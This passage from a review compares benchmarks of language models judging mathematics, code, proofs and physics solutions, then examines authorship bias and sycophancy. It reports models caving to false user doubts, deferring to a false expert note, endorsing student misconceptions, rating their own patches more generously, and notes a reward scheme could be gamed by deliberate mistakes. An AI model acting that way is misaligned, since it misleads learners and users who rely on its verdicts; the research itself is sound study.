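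| Tutor | Recognises the mistake | Locates it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.3 | 84.4 |
| Mistral | 93.2 | 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini | 63.0 | 39.6 |
| Phi-3 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| Expert human tutors | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| Novice human tutors (60 conversations) | 43.3 | 16.7 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Their lead over the expert tutors probably reflects teaching style more than judgement, because a teacher who has seen the mistake may ask a question that doesn't mention it. MRBench also can't be used to measure false alarms, because every conversation in it ends in a mistake or confusion.

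Maurya and colleagues also tried to replace the annotators with two small models, but the models' ratings mostly correlated negatively with people's. A larger grader with a detailed rubric does much better. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to label tutors' messages on five qualities, including whether the tutor correctly identified and located the student's mistake. After four rounds of work on the rubric, the model's agreement with three annotators on 180 messages ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the five qualities.

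*TutorGym* (2025) also includes correct work. It places models in existing tutoring software and has them label individual student actions as correct or incorrect. The next table shows results for a group of mathematics tutors covering ten topics.

| Model | Correct actions accepted | Incorrect actions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 36.2% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.1% | 25.1% | 53% |
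| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 42.6% | 35% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every column. GPT-4o scored lower than that on both kinds of action, which suggests that it misunderstood the state of the exercise or the labels, since not knowing the mathematics would give results near chance. A model judging a step in a half-finished exercise in a piece of software must first work out what the student is doing. These models are from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

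A reference solution makes the task much easier. Park and colleagues also report scores for their grade-school problems using a baseline prompt that apparently leaves out the teacher's solution. The table gives the percentage of English solutions in which each model found the first error.

| Model | Baseline | With the teacher's solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 90.4 |
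| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 | 67.0 |

People who ask a chatbot to check their homework seldom have a teacher's solution to paste in, so the baseline without one is closer to ordinary use. The smallest models gained most from seeing the teacher's solution, perhaps because they couldn't solve the problems themselves or because the longer prompt made the task clearer. The student solutions are all intentionally flawed, so this benchmark doesn't measure how often models mark correct work wrong either.

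### Right answers from real students

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, used 20,964 answers that real students gave, with explanations, to 15 questions on the mathematics platform Eedi. Expert raters had classified about 60% as correct with sound reasoning, 38% as wrong and showing a misconception, and 2% as correct but with flawed reasoning.

In one example, a student works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

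| Model | Sound explanations passed | Flawed reasoning detected behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, fine-tuned on Eedi data | 94.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.0% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 84% |

The last column covers only 61 answers, so each figure could easily be off by ten points. Even so, the small fine-tuned model clearly missed more flawed reasoning than Gemini. It had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which was enough to label nearly all of its training examples correctly. The Llama models detected about as much flawed reasoning as Gemini, but they also wrongly reported misconceptions in a third or more of the sound explanations.

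Most of the students whose correct answers Gemini flagged would have understood the question, even with a false-alarm rate of only 6%, because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare. Imran and Bulathwela calculate that, at its natural rate of 1.6%, Gemini would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real case it finds. Their figure seems to apply the false-alarm rate to every other student, including those with wrong answers, who do have a misconception. If only students with right answers are counted, the same rates give about 2.6 false alarms per real case.

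When Gemini had a larger budget for reasoning before it answered, its balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.2%. Imran and Bulathwela suggest that the model began to over-correct.

Two of the 15 questions account for 71% of the cases. One is the subtraction above, and the other is to find A in A/10 = 9/15, where several careless methods also give the correct answer, 6. The detection rates therefore depend heavily on how well models handle two mistakes. Teachers can prevent many such cases by choosing numbers for which the common mistakes give a wrong answer.

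A right final answer also makes errors more difficult to detect in harder mathematics. Imran and Bulathwela gave 400 flawed solutions from PRM800K to Gemini 3 Flash, half of which reached the right answer. The model detected the flaw in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong answer and 83% of those with a right one.

### Valid steps that the tutor did not expect

A critic can also misjudge a student's valid route when it differs from the expected one. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, studied this in propositional logic, where students derive a conclusion from premises by applying one rule at a time. For example, the premise ¬(¬G ∧ B) means it is not the case that G is false and B is true. De Morgan's law turns this into G ∨ ¬B, which means G is true or B is false.

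The team took 516 half-finished proofs from the logs of a university tutoring system. With only 15 rules available, a program could list every valid next step for each proof. This let the team sort steps into three types without asking anyone to mark them:

- An *optimal* step brings the proof closer to its conclusion by the shortest route.
- A *valid alternative* follows from the rules but doesn't bring the conclusion closer.
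- An *incorrect* step does not follow, or cites the wrong rule or the wrong premises.

Seven models from 2024 and 2025 each played a student and wrote a next step for every proof, with a rule and an explanation. The same models then acted as tutors and classified the steps. In every version of the task, the tutor's prompt contained the expert's next step. One version also gave the expert's rule and premises, and another added feedback from an earlier tutor.

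All the models recognised optimal steps, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99, but this was relatively easy because an optimal step usually matches the one in the prompt. They did much worse on steps that didn't match.

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
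| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Most of these models had a default verdict for steps that differed from the expert's. Llama rejected nearly all of these steps, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted most. GPT-4.1 and o3 were more balanced but still wrong about a third of the time.

The feedback had the same weakness. In one case, a student applied "double negation" to ¬(¬G ∧ B) and concluded G ∧ B. This is invalid because the premise is true and the conclusion false when G and B are both false. The tutor congratulated the student on the double negation. A second tutor, which was given this feedback and the full expert solution, called the student's step a good attempt and suggested De Morgan's law, but never said that the step was wrong. The prompts told tutors to acknowledge correct reasoning before addressing errors and to write no more than three sentences, which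 may have encouraged empty praise.

Giving the tutor the expert's rule and premises made almost no difference. The models also rejected simple valid alternatives slightly more often than complex ones. Yasir and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the models rather than from missing information or hard problems.

That conclusion needs some caution. The 10,836 judgements are exactly 516 steps for each of seven models in three versions, so each model seems to have judged only the steps it wrote. The models therefore faced different mistakes, and a model that makes a false step is likely to accept that step when judging it. This could make the rate of accepted errors higher than it would be on a student's work. Judging its own steps can't explain why Llama rejected 91% of the valid alternatives, although that figure comes from fewer than 50 steps.

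### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions, is the most widely used test of how well models locate errors in mathematics. To build it, Zheng and colleagues had twelve Qwen and Llama models solve problems from four existing collections. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and experts looked for the first error in each.

| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Errors behind right answers | Average steps in flawed solutions |
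|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 5.3 |
| MATH (competitions) | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 6.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 8.9 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiads) | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 8.6 |

The fourth column shows how often the experts found an error in solutions with a right final answer. On the hardest problems, this was more than half the time. The rate is much higher than the 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions by 2026 models, partly because the solvers in ProcessBench were weaker.

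In one benchmark problem, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The submitted solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 28°. Those two cosines have opposite signs, and the right answer is 152. The rule looks familiar because it holds for sine, and every calculation after it is correct, so a critic has to check the rule itself to find the error.

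When the benchmark appeared in 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did best. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about level with GPT-4o. Both were general models given only a prompt asking for a critique. Most of the public process reward models did worse than these and did not generalize to the harder problems. The process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels did better than most of the others.

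Scores have risen since then. In 2025, RefCritic's stronger critic reached an average F1 of 77.1. The reasoning model it started from already did better than the Qwen team's verifier trained on PRM800K, so learning to reason at length seems to have helped at least as much as training specifically to critique solutions. The same seems to be true in the DeepCritic experiments.

ProcessBench is getting easier in one respect, because critics improve while its solutions stay the same. Those solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier. A current critic that does well on them may do less well on the mistakes of a current solver, which are rarer and tend to occur on harder problems.

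### Student programs

*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) compared 18 models on real student code. The 6,081 answers came from four years of tests in an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. Teachers had marked each answer as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). Jukiewicz prompted each model to solve the task itself, compare its solution with the student's, and deduct nothing for ideas that the course had not yet covered.

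The measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when two graders always give the same mark. The version used here also falls if one grader is consistently stricter than the other. The last column compares each model's grades with the most common grade among all 18.

| Grader | Average grade | Agreement with teachers | Agreement with the models' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.73 | – | – |
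| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

No model agreed well with the teachers, and the newest and strongest ones agreed less than Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. But models that gave higher average grades also tended to agree more with the teachers, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across all 18 models. Haiku may have come first mainly because it gave the highest grades, not because it was better at spotting which programs were wrong.

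Teachers gave full marks to 3,854 answers and GPT-5 to 1,843, so GPT-5 withheld full marks from at least 52% of the answers that the teachers considered correct. This is a very high rate of false alarms if the teachers were right, but GPT-5 may have been closer to the truth if they overlooked bugs or rewarded a good attempt.

The study can't settle this, because it doesn't compare the grades with the results of running the programs. Jukiewicz suggests that the models' agreement may reflect the wisdom of a crowd, since teachers get tired and can be generous. But models can share a mistake. They all had the same prompt, and the rule that only answers meeting every requirement get full marks could have made them all harsh in the same way. Each model's grades also counted toward the majority they were compared with.

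The choice of model matters a great deal to a student, because the same set of answers would earn an average of 0.61 from Haiku and 0.29 from GPT-4.1 nano. Models from the same company usually gave similar grades, so a second opinion would add more if it came from a different company's model.

### Olympiad proofs

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 1,000 proofs that their models had written for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. In their benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, a critic sorts the proofs into four groups: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The groups are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

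The critic sees only the problem and the proof. Of five models from 2025 tested this way, OpenAI's o3 did best, choosing the right group for 54.0% of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 44.3%. A version of Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad but did not mark other proofs reliably. It chose the right group 50.2% of the time, although its marks were the closest to the experts' on average, about 1.3 points away on the seven-point scale.

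In another test, Luong and colleagues got a result that looks much better. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines, had it grade proofs by 14 models, and compared its average score for each model with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also reports close agreement between automatic scores and blind expert scores on these problems.

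A grader can rank models well by their average scores and still give many individual proofs the wrong mark. If marking errors are random, averaging over 30 problems makes them about 5.5 times smaller (the square root of 30). Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes penalized correct but unconventional proofs.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports newer results on individual proofs. The critics had the reference solution but not the marking guidelines, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked a sample of 200 proofs, while three cheaper open models marked all 1,000. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

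| Critic | Verdicts that match the experts' | Failing proofs passed | Passing proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (200 proofs) | 85.5% | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (200 proofs) | 84.0% | 20% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of the three open models | 86.3% | 16% | 9% |
| Pass only if all three agree | 87.9% | 7% | 22% |

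A program that failed every proof would match the experts on 71.5% of the smaller sample and 65.9% of the full set. The critics do well above that but are far from perfect. The two most expensive models recognised nearly all the good proofs but passed about one failing proof in five or six. Some of the failing proofs they passed had earned partial credit of 2 to 5 points, which the critics' prompt did not include as possible marks.

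On pass-or-fail decisions, the best cheap models were as accurate as the expensive ones. GPT-OSS cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude. But the ranking isn't stable. GPT-OSS led on the sample of 200 and fell behind DeepSeek on the full set, and its score on the same sample ranged from about 83% to 88% between runs.

Requiring three critics to agree before passing a proof lets through fewer than half as many flawed proofs as a majority vote, but rejects more than twice as many valid ones. This suits a researcher who wants to keep bad proofs out of a training set much better than it would suit a student with an unusual but valid proof.

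The scores of 54% and about 85% come from different tests, so the rise between them does not measure a year's progress. The earlier test had four possible grades and no reference solution, while the later one had two possible verdicts and a reference. Grayzel thinks having a reference leaves the critic less to work out, and cites another study in which cheap models without a reference were about ten points less accurate than the strongest ones.

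This matters for research because a referee reading a new proof has no reference solution. The 2025 test without a reference solution is closer to that situation, but its problems are much shorter than a research paper and all have known answers. Critics also missed many of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' more advanced collection.

### Stronger models or easier errors?

Srivatsa and colleagues reported in 2025 that models often failed to find the faulty step, while the 2026 models in the Boston statics tests identified it at least 90% of the time. Models have improved, but the errors in the newer tests also seem easier to find.

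Results for GPT-4o show how much the kind of error matters. With a reference, it found 63.6% of GPT-3.5's own errors in Srivatsa and colleagues' test and 94.4% of the planted errors in Park and colleagues' test. Some of the gap is because the solutions in the second set are shorter, which makes a random guess right at least 37% of the time, compared with 18% on the first set. Even allowing for this, GPT-4o got 55% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the first set and 91% on the second. Park and colleagues also included three worked examples in their prompt, which may have helped.

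The statics tests gave similar results. GPT-5.6 Luna solved fewer than two-thirds of the problems but found nearly all the planted errors. Planted errors can be easy to find, even for a model that couldn't have written the solution.

The effect of a stronger model is clearest when different models judge the same work. On ProcessBench, o1-mini had a higher combined score than GPT-4o, which means it found errors that GPT-4o missed or raised fewer false alarms. On the Eedi answers, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B detected about the same share of flawed reasoning, but Gemini accepted far more of the sound explanations. A test containing only flawed work would have shown little difference between them.

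However, a critic that does well on one kind of work can do badly on another. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected 19% of the good Olympiad proofs, but it flagged errors in 92% of the correct physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. A false-alarm rate measured on proofs may therefore be useless for predicting the rate on physics homework. The two tests differ in subject, prompt and what counts as an error, so they don't show why the rates are so far apart.

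The FERMAT tests showed that handwriting makes the task even more difficult. The effect of several independent errors is harder to assess from these benchmarks, because ProcessBench and the test by Park and colleagues label only the first error. A critic that finds that error gets full credit even if it stops there. A student who corrects the error and resubmits may still have a second mistake, and neither test measures whether the critic would have mentioned it.

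## How authorship and user pressure change the verdict

A model's verdict depends partly on whether the submission is in the user's turn or the model's own, and on what the user says about it, even though it should depend only on the problem and the submission.

### The same error in two turns

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests the effect of position by putting identical errors in either the user's turn or the model's own turn. In the *external* condition, the user gives a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and the model replies in a new turn. In the *internal* condition, the user only asks the question, and the software starts the model's turn with the wrong answer and lets the model continue. In the paper's example, the model corrects the user and explains that 1 + 1 is 2, but it stops without correcting the 3 in its own turn.

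Let P_u be the share of samples in which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in the user's turn, and P_m the share when the error is in its own turn. The *blind spot* is

B = 1 − P_m/P_u.

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The value is 0 if the model recovers equally often in both turns, and negative if it does better on errors in its own.

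Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Roughly, the models failed to fix almost two-thirds of the errors in their own output that they could fix in a user's message. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, and 448 PRM800K solutions with real model errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

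Models are not asked for a verdict in either condition, so the blind spot measures whether they correct errors unprompted, not whether they would judge the work correctly if asked. As in some earlier tests, a model can also succeed by solving the problem from scratch, and there are no correct samples to show how often it would flag correct work as wrong.

The effect was much smaller on models' natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's turn. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, because the rest may have been too hard for them in either position. The 64.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often moving a solution to the user's turn would help in ordinary use.

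### Why models leave their own errors alone

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The model could evidently correct these errors but usually didn't without the added word.

Tsui traces this to the training data. In five common collections of training conversations, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In OpenThoughts3, a collection written by reasoning models, the median example contains 170 such words. Reasoning models also have little or no blind spot. To test the explanation more directly, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, almost all outside mathematics, and its average blind spot fell from about 90% to 22%.

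The label on the turn also affects the model's activations. Tsui recorded the activations of two small models at the last token of each error and calculated the average difference between the two conditions. When the models processed errors in their own turn, subtracting this difference made them correct more of the errors, but shifting the activations in a random direction mostly did not. "Wait" hardly changed the activations along the direction of this difference, so it seems to work differently. The direction may not represent authorship itself, because the label and the position of the error always changed together.

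A paper from July 2026 proposes a mathematical cause. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, model how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows from one token to the next. If hₜ is the state at token t, the effect over T tokens is the product of matrices

F = ∏ₜ ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁.

Let ρ be the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of F. Repeated application of F amplifies some disturbances if ρ is above 1, and makes them all die out if it is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, because the model's confidence in its error then never fades. They also state that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if its relative strength κ, a number from 0 to 1, satisfies

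κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The proof of this second result fails because it assumes ρ + κ(1 + ρ) < 1, which makes κ smaller than the threshold, while the theorem requires it to be larger. When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any word should work. The paper concedes that the threshold is vacuous in this range, which is where the blind spot is supposed to occur. Its calculation for "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Tsui's explanation has much better support, because changing the training data changed the behaviour.

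### Rating a patch after writing it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked for explicit ratings, which are closer to verdicts. Models wrote patches (code changes) for real software issues, and unit tests determined which patches were correct. The models then rated each patch's correctness from 1 to 10 in one of three formats:

- *Fresh user turn*: the patch is in a new conversation, in the user's message, as a proposed solution.
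- *Previous turn*: the patch is in the assistant's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- *Same turn*: the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.

The measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

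AUROC = P(r⁺ > r⁻) + ½P(r⁺ = r⁻),

where r⁺ is the rating of the correct patch and r⁻ the rating of the incorrect one. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three correct patches get 9, 8 and 6, and two incorrect ones get 7 and 3. The correct patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the model becomes more generous to one incorrect patch and raises its 7 to an 8, the AUROC falls to 0.75. Adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged.

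The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh user turn, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. According to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for comparison, but according to the text, Claude Sonnet 4 produced both sets of ratings. The caption fits the design better, because the lower figures come from a model rating its own work.

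The drop means that the models raised their ratings of their own incorrect patches more than those of their own correct ones, so a developer couldn't fully fix the ratings by requiring a higher score for approval. The value of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that the trained SWE-CRITIX critic still misjudged about a fifth of coding runs, so the difference between formats is more informative than the value itself.

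On another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt presented them as the rater's own. A developer who tested a self-reviewing model on someone else's code would therefore miss the bias. It affects a user who asks a chatbot to check code it wrote a few messages earlier, but not one who pastes in their own program.

### What the user says about the work

When a submission appears in the user's turn, the user's opinion of it can also influence the verdict. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) describes an early test in which five assistants commented on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, first with a neutral prompt and again after being told that the user had written, liked or disliked the text. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Comments were more positive when the user liked the work or claimed to have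 written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. The test measured only tone, and a more positive comment can still contain the right verdict.

The assistants also changed their answers. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The team found a likely cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared to provide training data. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

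*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how a student's suggestions change a model's accuracy. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, either with no hint or after a student mentioned one or two of the options. Compared with no hint, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned only wrong options and rose by 14.7 points when the student suggested the right one. On one question, the model gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7% without a hint. After the student asked about C, the probability of B dropped to 1% and the probability of C was 98.9%.

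Students' suggestions influenced larger models less, but newer models did not always do better. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned in 6.2% of cases, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. These students gave only a letter, with no working to check, so the models had less evidence to use than a critic with a full solution.

### TrussTutor-Bench

Apostolakis and colleagues extended Arvin's design to complete worked solutions in TrussTutor-Bench, the source of the statics results in earlier sections. A truss is a frame of straight bars joined at their ends. The usual task is to find the force in a bar and whether it is in tension or compression. The benchmark has 200 such problems, 98 from textbooks and 102 written by the team. Two independent programs had to agree on every answer, and a person then checked the problem.

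Software turned the steps of each verified solution into numbered student work with diagrams. Thirteen models from 2026 first solved the problems and then judged this work in three versions:

- In all 200 problems, the solution is correct, but the student insists that it is wrong. The student says that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagree with it, asks where the mistake is, and tells the model not to reply that the work looks right.
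- In 163 problems, the first step has a sign error in the equation for turning forces, and later steps inherit it. The student asks only whether the work is correct.
- In 52 problems, the student calculates the forces correctly but swaps tension and compression. The question is again neutral.

A reply counted as right only if both the verdict and the step number were right. On flawed solutions, the models scored between 90.4% and 100%. Only 30 of 2,795 replies called a flawed solution correct, and most of the other failures named the wrong step.

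The sign error was always in step 1, and the swapped labels were in step 2 in 49 of the 52 problems. A program that called every solution incorrect and blamed step 1 would score 100% on the sign errors without reading any of them. The models had no information about this pattern, but the scores can't show whether they would find an error later in a solution.

The results on correct work varied much more. The table gives both scores for nine of the models.

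| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

A model that can't solve a problem might reject a correct solution because it doesn't understand it. Apostolakis and colleagues therefore also calculated each model's rejection rate on only the problems it had solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions to these problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0%. The pooled rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models and 34.6% for the three open ones.

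These rates don't measure sycophancy on its own. The effect of pressure is a model's false-alarm rate under pressure minus its rate after a neutral question, and the benchmark never shows a model correct work with a neutral question. GLM's 50% could mean that the student's insistence changed its verdict on nearly half the problems, or that GLM rejects nearly half of all correct solutions anyway. The second possibility is realistic, since DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected most of Yeadon and colleagues' correct physics solutions without any pressure from a student.

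The student's message also contains evidence, since a professor and an answer key that both disagree with a solution are a good reason to doubt it. Suppose a critic has checked the work and is 95% sure it is correct, or odds of 19 to 1. If students write such a message 20 times as often about wrong work as about correct work, the odds fall to 19 to 20, and rejection becomes the better guess. A critic that is 99.9% sure should still be about 98% sure after reading the message. Part of a model's resistance to pressure may therefore come from checking more thoroughly. But the ability to solve the problems explains only part of the variation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon solved nearly the same share of problems and confirmed very different shares of the correct work.

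The team used one wording of the complaint and ran each model once per problem, partly because the full benchmark cost about $2,000. The models also had different reasoning settings. Under pressure, most models did worse on problems the team wrote than on textbook problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol did 19.1 points worse. This may be because models are less likely to change their verdicts on published problems they saw in training, but the team did not test this. If that is the reason, students with problems written by their own instructors would get the least reliable answers.

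### Pressure with a neutral control

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison, though for a different task. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed jobs such as moving a database or fixing a bug. The judges could open the files, query the database and run code. Each judged a job three times without a note, and the majority result was its neutral verdict. It then judged the job three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

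The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved, as the task required, but still marked the work as failed. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge likewise checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

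A note claiming that a particular fault was present had a much larger effect than one asking the judge to check for it, and a claim from an expert had more effect than one from another language model. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five task sets, judges were easier to persuade to reject good work than to approve bad work. This supports the view that some of the TrussTutor-Bench rejections were responses to pressure, but the effect of students' messages may differ in size.

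Students also press in the other direction, by insisting that a mistake is right. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with 252 misconceptions from six subjects. A student states the misconception, the tutor replies, and the student uses one of three kinds of pressure. The table shows how often the tutor gave in on its second reply.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
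|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms that don't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| An appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2 when the student appealed to authority or feelings.

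The overall rates are probably too low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. When people reviewed 98 replies on which the two models had agreed, they found 10 more in which the tutor had given in. If that share held for all such replies, the true rate would be above 20%. The test scored only the second reply, so it can't show how many of these tutors had corrected the student the first time.

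### Rewarding changes of answer

A model can avoid giving in by never changing its mind, but then it also ignores good criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, use reinforcement learning to separate the two cases. A model answers a science question, receives a comment that opposes, supports or neutrally questions its answer, and then answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

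| First answer | Second answer | Name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for the first two rows and the same for the last two. Suppose that changing a right answer always makes it wrong, and changing a wrong one fixes it half the time. If q is the probability that the first answer is right, keeping it has an average reward of 0.6q − 0.1(1 − q), and changing it has an average reward of −q + 0.45(1 − q). Changing has the higher average reward only if q is below about 26%. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the threshold would be 33%. Under ReCrit, a model therefore needs stronger evidence that its first answer is wrong to justify changing it.

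The scheme rewards a corrected mistake more than an answer that was right from the start. If training also rewarded the first reply, a model could gain by making deliberate mistakes. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving most of the credit to the second reply. They also vary the attitude of the comments so that the model can't learn that criticism always means it should change its answer.

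The table shows how each part affected a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science. The middle columns are percentages of all questions.

| Training, with each row adding to the one above | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Separate rewards for the four cases | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
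| Adjusted weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| More weight on the second reply | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| An extra model that settles the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

The final-answer reward increased corrections and harmful changes by about the same amount, so the two increases cancelled out. Separate rewards made corrections much more common, and the next two refinements made harmful changes rarer than before training.

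The complete system, shown in the last row, uses an extra model that reads the question and both answers, reasons briefly and chooses a final answer. This step raises accuracy, but the system abandons 9.8% of its initially correct answers, compared with 5.9% for the untrained model and 3.6% without the extra step. A developer who mainly wants to prevent sycophancy would do better to leave that step out.

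ReCrit trains a model to defend or correct its own multiple-choice answers, not to judge a user's work. To adapt it, a developer could train the model on correct and incorrect submissions that users praise, doubt or don't comment on, and reward verdicts that match the label regardless of the user's opinion. The submissions without comments would also provide the neutral control that TrussTutor-Bench lacks.

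### Fresh turns and neutral questions

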